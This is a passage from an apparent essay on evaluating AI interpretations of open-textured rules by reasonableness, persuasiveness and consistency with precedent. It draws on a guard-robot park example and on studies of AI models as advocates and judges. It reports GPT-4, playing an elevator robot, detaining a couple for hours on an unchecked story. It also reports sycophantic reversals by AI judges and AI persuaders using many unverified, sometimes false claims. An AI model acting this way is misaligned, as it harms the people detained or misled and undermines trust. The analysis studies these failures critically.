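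The mismatch may come from the word "global". In the taxonomy, "local" qualities belong to a single argument and "global" ones to its role in the whole discussion, but Licato applies "global" to the audience.

An argument can be reasonable under one definition and unreasonable under the other. Suppose the guard robot admits the charity scooters because the association has always welcomed this group, and both the residents and the riders are content. The argument has helped end the dispute among the people involved, which counts in its favour under the taxonomy. But a stranger might think past favours to one group are a poor reason to bend a rule, which counts against the argument under Licato's definition. Now suppose the robot refuses to admit the scooters, arguing that rules should apply to everyone alike. The public could accept that principle, but the robot has ignored the riders' point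 that the rule itself provides for exceptions. This omission is a failure of reasonableness under the taxonomy, whereas Licato would treat it mainly as a failure of cogency.

Anyone who mixes the definitions can therefore count an unanswered objection twice or miss it. Later studies have also changed the wording. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) assesses whether an argument covers both sides of the issue. The simplified definitions in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) leave out the audience and treat an argument as globally acceptable if its reasons and conclusion could all be true together. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) again requires the audience's acceptance. Two systems with the same score for "reasonableness" may therefore have been judged by different definitions.

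One can combine the definitions by asking whether an argument helps settle the dispute and deals with the objections in a way that a general audience could accept. One must still decide who belongs to that audience.

### The universal audience

The idea of using a general audience as a standard for arguments comes from Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca's *The New Rhetoric*, first published in French in 1958. They held that people argue to win the agreement of an audience, and that argumentation is therefore entirely "relative to the audience to be influenced". Because this seems to leave no way to tell a good argument from successful demagoguery, they also considered the quality of the audience the speaker has in mind.

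According to course notes from McMaster University, the treatise calls argumentation "persuasive" if the speaker claims it is valid only for a particular audience, and "convincing" if the speaker presumes it will win over every rational being. The difference depends on the speaker's aim, not on how many people agree. Speakers imagine this universal audience of all rational people, basing it on what they know of others and trying to get beyond the disagreements they are aware of. They claim that this audience ought to agree.

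The guard robot can apply this method to the residents who complained about noise and the riders who want their picnic. The argument that the picnic is for a good cause may satisfy the riders, but a resident who doesn't care about the cause has no reason to accept it. Both groups can accept that the rule protects people's enjoyment of the park, so an argument for the exception that starts from that purpose has a better claim to general acceptance. It must still show that one noisy afternoon would not spoil that enjoyment.

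The method is less helpful when somebody still disagrees. According to the McMaster notes, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca allow the speaker to disqualify a few stubborn dissenters or, if there are too many, to appeal to an elite. The robot could dismiss the riders as self-interested, or the residents as oversensitive, and so reach whichever result it preferred. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca partly acknowledge the problem. In a passage quoted on the podcast Mere Rhetoric (2016), they concede that an outsider can regard any speaker's universal audience as a particular one. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002), a conference paper, makes the related criticism that the concept alternates between the agreement of literally everyone, which no speaker can obtain, and an agreement by right that in practice concerns a well-read few.

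Surveying real people would avoid this arbitrariness, but it would measure acceptance rather than acceptability. *The Social Epistemology of Argument* defines acceptance as a fact about an audience and acceptability as a judgment about what the audience ought to accept. If most residents disliked the riders, they might accept a bad argument for sending the riders away. But the robot's picture of reasonable people may be wrong, and one comment in the McMaster University notes treats the actual audience's reaction as important evidence of whether it is. If the residents keep rejecting the robot's arguments, the robot has some reason to revise its picture.

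The Finnish legal theorist Aulis Aarnio proposed a narrower audience for legal interpretation in *The Rational as Reasonable* (1987). He doubted that people with no values in common could agree on how to read a statute, however well they argued. He held that interpreters should seek the reading that a majority could accept in an idealised legal community, whose members share basic values and follow the rules of rational discussion. In the park example, this community might be the residents, imagined as calm and well informed, who can weigh charity against quiet by standards they share. But the rule also binds visitors, and if the riders come from another neighbourhood, they may have no place in the majority that decides their case. An interpreter who applies Aarnio's test must therefore first decide whether the community consists of the people who made the rule or everyone who has to obey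 it.

### The duty to answer objections

The philosopher Ralph Johnson relied less on defining an audience. In *Manifest Rationality* (2000), he divided an argument into an "illative core", the reasons and the conclusion they support, and a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer replies to objections and rival positions. He considered an argument incomplete if it had only the core.

Under Johnson's duty, an objection needs an answer whoever raises it, so a visitor to the park has the same standing as a resident. If the robot grants the exception, it must answer the resident who points out that the rule exists to limit noise. If it refuses, it must explain to the riders why a charity picnic is not an "ethical" reason.

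Ohler (2003) argued that Perelman's idea of reasonableness can justify making these replies an essential part of an argument, while Johnson's account of rationality does not. A speaker who wants reasonable people to agree has to address the objections they would raise. This brings back the question of the audience, because nobody can answer every possible objection and the robot needs some view of which ones a reasonable person would raise.

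An argument can also mention an objection without answering it. He and colleagues print an exchange from 2024 in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, played a robot operating an elevator. The robot had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. An earlier passenger had told it of a deadly virus and a citywide lockdown. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept the elevator where it was. It still kept the doors closed after being told that eight hours had passed and that the couple had spent much of that time yelling to be let out.

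GPT-4 addressed the objection that imprisonment is itself a harm, and judged it the smaller harm. But it never tried to check the story it relied on to detain the couple. Neither the couple nor most bystanders could reasonably accept an argument with that gap. One exchange with an old model shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

### Disagreement among ordinary readers

The choice of audience matters more when people disagree about what open terms cover. In a 2019 survey, Licato and colleagues found low agreement on phrases from codes of ethics, which suggests that people often do disagree. The raters' written justifications help to show where they differed.

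In one scenario, a massage therapist brushes her teeth every morning. The question is whether this counts as "projecting a professional image". Three raters gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 because clean teeth are part of good hygiene. The fourth gave it 1 because she should brush her teeth anyway. The raters disagreed about whether an ordinary daily task can count. Nobody disputed that brushing is one, and no further fact about the therapist would settle the disagreement.

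Other disagreements came partly from missing facts. In one scenario, a chemist earns more than colleagues in similar roles, and the raters had to decide whether the employer is "providing fair compensation". One rater gave this a 5, reasoning that better than market pay is more than fair. Two gave it a 1, reasoning that people in similar roles should earn similar amounts. The scenario doesn't explain the difference in pay. An AI system could ask for the reason before arguing, but it would still have to decide whether "fair" means fair to this chemist or fair among colleagues.

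Raters were more decided when a scenario stated a person's motive, but they did not agree much more with each other. In scenarios that gave a reason for the action, 67% of ratings were at one end of the scale, against 53% in scenarios with none of the features the researchers labelled. The average spread of ratings within a scenario was almost the same, at 0.851 and 0.879. The comparison was exploratory, and the researchers had not assigned motives to scenarios at random.

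An average rating can hide such splits. In the case of a chemist who filled out his tax report, one rater saw no connection to "protecting the public interest" and gave a 1, while another gave a 5 because taxes are public funds. Their average of 3 would suggest that both were undecided. Romberg and colleagues recommend keeping individual ratings so that valid minority views are not lost. They found individual ratings in only 24 of the 103 argument-quality datasets they reviewed.

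A lone dissenter may also make a valid point. Three raters gave a 5 and one gave a 1 when asked whether a veterinarian who beats a noisy dog has a "deficient character". The dissenter agreed that the beating showed a deficiency, but read the phrase together with the rest of the rule, which requires veterinarians to report deficient colleagues. Licato and colleagues call this a contrarian argument and warn that a malicious person could use a non-standard reading to mislead an AI system. They also observe that lawyers often use surrounding words to limit a phrase. Rather than discard every outlying reading, a system would do better to answer the argument, for instance by pointing out that a duty to report bad character does not change what bad character is.

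The dataset is limited as evidence about a general audience because all the raters had to have a US graduate degree, and the researchers collected no other information about them. Other datasets share this problem. Romberg and colleagues found only five whose creators had chosen raters to balance social characteristics such as gender or political ideology. In addition, the 2019 survey recorded people's own readings without having them reply to one another, so it shows only that readers disagree at first. Reasonableness concerns whether they would still disagree after hearing a good argument, which the survey did not test.

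Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida tested the dispute between Hart and Fuller in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020). They asked people whether someone had broken a rule in cases where the rule's wording and purpose could conflict. Both influenced the answers, but the wording had the stronger effect overall. People relied more on purpose under conditions that favoured a spontaneous answer, and more on the wording under conditions that favoured analysis.

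This complicates the appeal to an idealised audience. Tom, the boy with the bicycle, relies on the rule's purpose, and the park guardian relies on its ordinary meaning. If careful thought leads people to favour the text, Tom might find it easier to persuade passers-by than Aarnio's rational community. That wouldn't necessarily make his argument worse, because people who analyse a rule may just pay more attention to its words. But a system that predicts what "people" would accept has to specify whether they are answering at a glance or after reflection.

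### Reasonable interpreters

He and colleagues replace the audience with a set of "reasonable interpreters". Each interpreter applies an interpretive strategy to a set of rules and judges whether an AI system's behaviour in a given scenario complies with them. A strategy is reasonable if the resulting reading relies on the text of the rules (relevance), the strategy has legal or practical support (groundedness), and the reasoning is coherent and free of contradictions (consistency).

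They again measure disagreement by entropy, calculated from the share of reasonable interpreters who reach each judgment about a scenario. For yes-or-no judgments, entropy with base-2 logarithms runs from 0 to 1. If twelve interpreters considered the scooter exception, an 11 to 1 vote would give about 0.41, an 8 to 4 vote about 0.92, and an even split 1. High entropy suggests that the rules, or the range of acceptable strategies, need to be more specific.

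One remedy is to tell every interpreter which strategy to use, as the researchers did when they gave five models the same canon. Leaving fewer strategies to choose from can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues reason that it cannot. If ten of twelve interpreters answer yes and two answer no, the entropy, which measures disagreement, is 0.65, but if only one from each side remains, it rises to 1. In the experiment with five models, some instructions created new disagreement. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve strategies removed more disagreement than it introduced.

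The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. Ideally, the new version would minimise disagreement in the worst case, with a penalty for undesirable changes such as straying too far from the original text. To test this, the researchers simulated twelve interpreters by giving one model each of the twelve strategies in turn, then picked five rules on which they disagreed. A smaller model proposed revisions, using conversations in which at least four of the twelve had dissented.

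The researchers compared two ways of producing revisions. In one, they prompted the smaller model for ten candidates at a time and kept the one with the least disagreement. In the other, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for agreement and 20% for staying close to the original wording. The table paraphrases the best revisions that most of seven human annotators thought kept the original meaning. The entropy figures are averages over 5,000 new conversations.

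| Original duty of a response | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
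| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The reductions are large, but the first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty to refrain. A chatbot's reply with a soup recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it satisfies the original duty to oppose torture but agree that it satisfies the revised duty not to promote it. Some of the reduction therefore probably comes from asking an easier question.

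The prompted revisions failed to preserve the meaning of the rules, according to the annotators' scores. For example, the duty to minimize long-term risks for humanity became a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Interpreters should easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the rule no longer expresses the original duty. The researchers conclude that a human should review the rules at the end of the process.

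He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent interpretations may still not match what the rulemaker intended. They chose the twelve strategies ad hoc from American legal practice, and other ethical, political or cultural traditions might yield different readings. In a separate check, three or four strategies accounted for most of the disagreement, so either reasonable readings vary less than they had assumed or their list has gaps. All the scenarios came from one collection of chatbot conversations. They add that people sometimes have good reasons to want an ambiguous rule.

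The framework also measures the models' verdicts, not their arguments. The prompts told the models to answer yes or no, in some cases with a confidence score, and to give no explanation. Because the strategies resemble established legal methods, the researchers assumed they met the three criteria. The researchers could not check from these answers whether a model's reasoning was coherent, let alone whether it answered an objection that a resident or a scooter rider might raise.

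The homeowners' association could nearly eliminate disagreement about its noise rule by deleting the clause on reasonable exceptions. All twelve interpreters would then agree that any motorized device louder than 75 dB must stay out, including an ambulance with its siren on. But hardly anyone would accept the argument for stopping the ambulance.

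## Persuasiveness: whether the argument convinces the people it is addressed to

Persuasiveness depends on whether an audience actually accepts an argument, while reasonableness depends on whether the audience could accept it. One can measure persuasiveness by asking people how much they agree with a claim before and after they hear an argument for it.

Suppose the homeowners' association meets to decide about the charity scooters. The guard robot argues from redundancy that "ethical" must add something to "emergency" in the exception clause. But the residents have had a noisy summer and don't care how the clause was drafted, and nobody changes their mind. The treasurer then announces that the city banned scooters from every park last year. There is no such ban, but nobody at the meeting knows that, and they vote unanimously to keep the scooters out. Despite its false premise, the treasurer's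 argument was more persuasive than the robot's cogent one.

A different audience could have reversed both results. A room of lawyers might have accepted the robot's argument, and one resident who worked for the city could have corrected the treasurer. A measure of an argument's persuasiveness therefore means little without a description of the audience.

### Reasons for and against the standard

Licato includes persuasiveness because an AI system's owners, the public and the people who oversee it will never accept it if it cannot convince anyone that its readings are correct. He imagines an "oracle", a black box that always gives the best reading of a rule, with a confidence figure but no arguments. He would prefer a system that argues, even if both gave exactly the same readings, partly because the oracle could not persuade the people with a stake in the result. Explaining how the oracle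 works would not solve this, because for Licato an explanation helps people understand how a system produced an output, while an argument is meant to persuade them to accept it.

People often comply with decisions they think are wrong. A company that loses a lawsuit pays the damages because the court has authority over it, even if the company disagrees with the judgment. If the residents accept that the robot is in charge of the gate, it can enforce a reading of the rule that most of them reject. Licato's reason is therefore stronger for audiences that can switch the robot off or rewrite its rule than for those who only have to obey it.

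Licato also suspects that some interpretations become correct once the proper authorities have considered the arguments for them, much as a preacher makes two people married by pronouncing them so in the proper setting. Persuading those authorities would then be part of what makes a reading correct. However, lawyers still criticise rulings that bind them, and courts sometimes overrule their own earlier decisions. If the treasurer's story had convinced a court, the ruling would have been binding but still based on a false premise.

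The right to a hearing provides a better argument for the standard. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a hearing is fair only if the judge is open to persuasion by either side. But they add that the decision must still be the judge's own. A judge who always agrees with the more skilled advocate is as bad as one who never changes their mind. On this view, judges should respond to the merits of arguments, not to the skill of whoever presents them.

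This is also why Licato does not want a system to aim only to persuade. Whether an argument convinces someone often depends more on that person's disposition than on whether the argument is true or cogent, and empty rhetoric and emotional appeals can work well. A system built only to persuade would also have no reason to give the real grounds for its decision if other grounds were more convincing.

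### AI models as advocates and judges

The robot is also an audience, because the scooter riders try to persuade it. Suttle and Lillis tested how easily a better or worse advocate changes the decisions of AI models acting as judges.

The researchers used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They took the dissents as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree, so none of the cases had an agreed right answer. Four models acted as advocates: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides, of up to 300 words each. For half of the arguments, the models received only the facts and the central legal question. For the other half, they also received a summary of the parties' arguments in the real case.

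The 20 judges were large and small models, most of them tested at two levels of reasoning. In each trial, a judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and decided who should win. The judges made about 24,000 decisions in all.

Each advocate appeared on either side at random. If the quality of the arguments made no difference to a judge, every advocate should therefore have won about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured how far each judge departed from this:

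*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates, and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, *p* is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. *p* is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most one-sided pairing, typically GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

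A low score is hard to interpret because the judge may have kept to its own view of the case, or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one and be choosing more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to tell these apart. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. In the other, they had a judge decide a case without any arguments and then gave it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. They did this once without showing the judge its first answer and once with that answer in the conversation.

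| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins in the most one-sided pairing | Decisions that changed when the order was reversed | Changed after a one-sided argument, first answer hidden | Changed after a one-sided argument, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the later tests) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
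| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano has the lowest persuadability in the first column, which covers arguments written without the summary of the real case, but this seems to come from failing to tell which argument was better. Reversing the order of the arguments changed 58% of its decisions, whereas tossing a coin would change about half. It also gave way to most one-sided arguments. The large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly kept their first answers in the one-sided test. They also significantly favoured one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, across arguments by different advocates, which suggests that they had their own views of the cases.

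Reversing the order, which has no legal significance, changed the winner in 11% of trials even for the most consistent judges. Grimmelmann and colleagues found similar fragility when they reworded the questions in other legal experiments.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of one-sided trials when it could not see its first answer, but in 55% when it could. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, in which models trained to be helpful tend to go along with the user. They found that the problem largely disappears when two advocates disagree, because there is no single user to agree with. This matters for the guard robot because the leader of the scooter group would speak to it at the gate with no resident present. The results suggest that the robot should not decide until it, or a second system, has made the case for the residents.

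The study did not include human judges, so it does not show whether experienced judges would be less influenced by a skilled advocate than these models were. Most of the models date from 2025. Suttle and Lillis do not claim to know how persuadable a judge should be.

### What moved the AI judges

The stronger advocates' success would be less worrying if it came from raising better legal points. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself, giving only one version the summary of the real arguments. They ran eight such contests, with two advocates and four judges. The version with the summary won more often in all eight, taking between 51% and 68% of the trials, but only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. The content of the arguments therefore makes some difference, but usually a small one.

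The differences between countries also suggest that advocates do not persuade by style alone. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the judges were more persuadable in the American cases than in the Irish ones. Models probably know more American law than Irish law, because more American material is available to train them, but this should not matter much if only style persuades. The evidence is weak, because the differences between the three jurisdictions were statistically significant in only 13 comparisons, and the five cases from each country may also differ in other ways.

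Suttle and Lillis then asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case, and choose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the models respond to some features that the graduates did not think important.

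The comparison cannot show how much of the judges' movement is due to argument quality, because the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs. Their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was 0.116, not far above the 0 expected by chance, so there was hardly a shared expert opinion to compare the models with. The graduates were also predicting what would persuade a judge, and might have ranked the arguments differently if asked which premises best supported the conclusion.

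Of the 20 judges, five significantly favoured the side that made more separate arguments and three favoured the side that made fewer. These last three were Gemini 3 Pro at both reasoning levels and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning.

Submissions that relied mainly on the text of a rule did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose, but the type of argument may not be the reason. Advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, so a weak position could explain both the choice of argument and the loss. The result therefore doesn't necessarily count against Tom, who argues from purpose that his bicycle is not a vehicle. The labels for argument type are also rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them, and when Suttle and Lillis compared its labels with people's on 50 submissions, the main type matched in only half.

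### AI systems and human audiences

The best evidence on how well AI systems persuade people comes from politics and fundraising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text message, typically for about 14 minutes, with either a person or an AI model. The researchers did not tell them which. Afterwards they rated the position again, and the researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

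The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved them by 4.6 points more. The models also outperformed professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

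In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers had raised money for this charity or came from a firm that had. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Speed and length seem to explain most of the advantage. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models sent an average of 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received about eight hours of coaching. The limits also cut the checkable factual claims a model made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

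The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people changed their minds, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people are persuaded by the number of claims they hear, whether or not the claims are true. The correlation is between group averages, so it does not show that adding a false claim to a particular conversation would make it more persuasive.

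Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

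These results do not show that a persuasive model has to be inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed existing models to persuade but did not train any model to do so, so the experiments do not test whether such training would lower accuracy. It might, because if an audience responds to false claims as readily as to true ones, rewarding a model for persuading that audience does not reward it for checking its facts. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, does not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because somebody could use them to train more persuasive models.

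In an interpretive argument, the relevant falsehoods would include invented precedents and false accounts of how an association has applied its rule. The claim about the treasurer's scooter ban is an example. A resident who hears 37 such claims in 15 minutes is unlikely to check any of them.

### From policy debates to rules

The results for human audiences apply most directly when an AI system explains a decision to a member of the public who has no adviser. A resident who messages the guard robot to complain is much like the participants, because they face long, instant replies from a system with far more information about the rule. The resident could lose the argument because they cannot keep up.

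These findings apply less well to a contested case. The participants heard from one persuader, and nobody replied. In court, the other side has a strong interest in finding any invented precedent, and the judge usually has to give reasons that a higher court can examine. Legal argument is also narrower than political argument, because an advocate can't appeal to just anything that might change a listener's mind and has to connect each point to the rule through one of the recognised canons.

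The finding about quantity applies only partly to AI judges. Suttle and Lillis limited every argument to 300 words, and some advocates still won far more often than others. The number of arguments significantly affected some AI judges' decisions, and with some of those judges, fewer arguments worked better. Limiting the length of submissions may therefore keep a human audience from being overwhelmed, but an AI judge's decision may still depend on the advocate's skill.

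The fading of the effects is also little comfort where rules are concerned, because people may decide how a rule applies before the effects fade. A voter who changes their mind in May can change it back before an election in November. But if the residents vote to exclude the scooters on the evening they hear the argument, the picnic is cancelled even if they think differently by the following spring.

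Neither study compares interpretive arguments made by people with those made by models. The advocates in the legal experiment were all AI models, and the debaters and canvassers were not interpreting rules. A direct comparison would need lawyers and models to argue over the same open-textured phrases before the same audience, with each taking both sides, in scenarios where both sides have good arguments. The models' success against champion debaters suggests they would probably persuade lay readers at least as well as most people could, but trained lawyers might look for different things in an argument.

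### Biased and manipulable audiences

Licato anticipates the objection that the audience may be biased or may be swayed by a demagogue. For instance, if most residents dislike teenagers, the most persuasive argument against the scooters might be that teenagers ride them.

He replies that persuasiveness is only one of five standards, and that he would let it break a tie only after the system has made its arguments as hard to defeat as it can. He also thinks this process filters out irrational rhetoric. An argument that appeals to dislike of teenagers is easy to attack, since the riders' age has nothing to do with noise or charity, so it should be eliminated before anyone considers how popular it is. He reports that argument games designed in his laboratory, which use a form of this process, can counter irrelevant arguments, irrelevant evidence and conspiratorial thinking.

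The first part of the reply is right, within limits. A system that also checks whether its premises are true would refuse to use the treasurer's argument, however convincing its audience found it. The second part depends on who is looking for the weaknesses. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could have challenged the false claims they heard, but they mostly did not notice them. An argument can therefore go unchallenged by its audience even if it is easy to defeat.

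Licato says that when no argument can convince someone, the best a system can hope for is to leave them without an effective counterargument. That is a fair aim if the system has answered their objections, but a person may also have no effective counterargument because they ran out of time to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the models' long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to assess the claims and argue back. A system that counted only the objections it received would count it as a success whether it had answered people's objections or left them no time to raise any.

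The filter could use an AI model in place of the audience to find and weigh the attacks. Licato acknowledges that his definition of minimal defeasibility already relies on some idea of what makes an argument strong. If an AI judge supplies that idea, persuasiveness would influence the filter that was supposed to limit its effect. Suttle and Lillis found that their judges' view of which side was stronger varied with the advocate and sometimes with the order of the arguments.

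Unequal resources make this worse. Licato accepts that the side with more expensive lawyers may argue better, but he sees this as a problem with how people carry out adversarial debate rather than with the idea itself. In the legal experiment, replacing one AI model with another changed who won many of the cases. A scooter group with a better model than the residents have could gain the same advantage.

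Licato's reply therefore works against crude appeals to prejudice, which a competent opponent can easily expose, but it is less convincing against a fluent argument with a false premise that the audience cannot check. Persuasiveness is more informative if the audience has also heard from an equally capable opponent, if the result is the same whichever side goes first, and if somebody has checked the facts. At the association's meeting, a phone call to the city before the vote would have been enough to check them.

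## Consistency with precedent, other rules and interpretive norms

The treasurer's story about a city ban on scooters swayed the residents because a real ban would have settled the matter. A homeowners' association cannot permit what the city forbids, however good its reasons. Licato expects inconsistent or legally unacceptable readings from a system that considers each rule in isolation.

His standard of consistency with precedent and norms combines several demands, and an argument can meet some of them but not others. A reading should not contradict other rules, should treat like cases alike, and should fit the principles behind the rules. The argument for it should use methods that lawyers accept.

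### Contradiction and incoherence

If a national law allows ambulances to cross any park in an emergency, the guard robot cannot read "no vehicles in the park" as an order to stop an ambulance from doing so. The rules conflict if "vehicle" has its ordinary sense, but reading the word as not covering ambulances removes the conflict.

When no reading removes the conflict, lawyers have to choose between the rules. Bench-Capon's *Open Texture and Argumentation* lists three principles for choosing: prefer the more specific rule, the more recent one, or the one with the higher authority. A program can easily apply each principle, but they may give different answers, as when the national law has higher authority but the bylaw is newer. Even "more specific" is unclear here, because the bylaw is more specific about the place and the national law about the vehicle. The computer scientist Henry Prakken,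 who modelled such conflicts in the 1990s, at first always preferred the more specific argument. He later accepted that people can also argue about which principle has priority.

In *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978), Neil MacCormick calls rules consistent if they do not contradict one another, and coherent if a common set of principles or values justifies them. A bylaw that admitted green mopeds and excluded red ones would be consistent, since every rider could obey it, but it would be incoherent unless somebody could name a value that the distinction served.

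Ronald Dworkin made coherence central to legal interpretation in *Law's Empire* (1986). He thought a judge should look for principles that fit past decisions well enough and also show them in their best light. He compared the judge to a novelist who takes over an unfinished book and must write a chapter that suits the earlier ones. One of his examples of incoherence is a law that would make abortion a crime only for women born in even years. Such a law might be a fair compromise between two political camps, but neither camp's principles would justify treating women differently by birth year.

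Coherence is harder to check than contradiction because different principles can fit the same decisions. Suppose an association has limited noise in a park but let an annual charity picnic go ahead. One interpreter may conclude that the association values good causes above quiet, and another that it tolerates any rare disturbance. A loud birthday party held once a year would be allowed under the second principle but not the first.

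The residents may also have compromised without agreeing on any principle. A coherent reading would then attribute to them a view that none of them holds. A defender of Dworkin can answer that somebody has to extend the compromise to new cases, and that doing so on a principle is fairer than doing so at random.

### Accepted methods of interpretation

A robot might reach a sound reading of "ethical reasons" by running an online poll, but a court would not accept that method. Legal cultures differ in which methods they accept. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, give the example of a statute that allows 15 days for an appeal. A party files on day 16 because its lawyer was in hospital. A formalistic judge, who gives priority to the wording, dismisses the appeal because the statute contains no exception. A less formalistic judge accepts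 it, citing the purpose of the deadline and the right of access to a court.

Lawyers disagree about which methods are formalistic. In Germany, an argument from legislative history could count as formalistic because it concerns what the legislature meant. Koref and colleagues classify such arguments as non-formalistic, and American textualists reject them altogether. An AI system therefore has to identify which country's norms apply.

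AI models can do part of the checking. Koref and colleagues had legal experts label 9,183 paragraphs from 272 decisions of two Czech supreme courts with eight types of argument, including arguments from wording, purpose and case law. They trained models to do the same. The best models reached a balanced F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken labels, of 82.6% at finding the paragraphs with arguments and 77.5% at naming the types. Scholars had often called Czech courts formalistic, largely on anecdotal evidence, and the labelled decisions challenge that reputation. A system designed to match the reputation might therefore have argued more formalistically than Czech judges do.

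The association could use a classifier like this to compare the kinds of argument that the robot and a court tend to use, but the classifier doesn't assess whether the robot uses them well. Koref and colleagues warn that counting arguments can mislead when a single decisive principle outweighs many minor references to the text.

### The mopeds

Licato's mini-moped riders have grounds to complain that the robot treated like cases differently, because it sent some riders away at a confidence score of 50.01% and ignored others at 49.99%. The technician thinks small differences in the mopeds' colour or noise, or in the riders' appearance, may explain the different scores. The residents made the rule because of noise, so noise is relevant, but colour and appearance are not.

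Any sharp limit separates nearly identical cases, so the small gap between the scores is not the main fault. Under the later noise rule, a moped at 75.01 dB has to stay out and one at 74.99 dB may come in. But a rider who fails the noise test can find out what counted against her, ask for a second measurement and buy a better silencer. The association can also defend the number by explaining that residents complained about noise and that a limit had to be set somewhere. Nobody can defend the 50% line in this way, because the score reflects the network's confidence and not any feature of mopeds that the association chose to regulate.

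Licato illustrates the same problem with scooters. His oracle, which gives no arguments, allows one charity group an exception at 50.01%. The next day it turns away another group, raising money for a different cause, at 49.99%. A system that gave its arguments could explain whether the second group had the same claim. If it admitted the first group because charity deserves support, it should admit the second as well. If it admitted the first because residents would put up with one noisy day, it may be able to refuse the second.

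### The result and reason models of precedent

In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, the philosopher John Horty (2011) formalizes this kind of reasoning and asks how past decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them some freedom. His models represent a case by its factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side. A precedent has a set *F* of factors favouring the side that won, a set *A* of factors favouring the side that lost, and a reason *R*, which consists of the factors in *F* that the court relied on.

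The **result model** ignores the court's reason. Take a new case with a set *F*′ of factors for the side that won the precedent and a set *A*′ against it. That side must win again if:

*F* ⊆ *F*′ and *A*′ ⊆ *A*

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", so the new case must have every factor that favoured the winner of the precedent and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. The same side's position is then at least as strong as it was in the precedent, which is strong enough to win.

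The **reason model** treats the precedent as a ranking of reasons. Let *V* be any set of factors for the winning side and *U* any set for the losing side. The precedent ranks *V* above *U* if:

*R* ⊆ *V* and *U* ⊆ *A*

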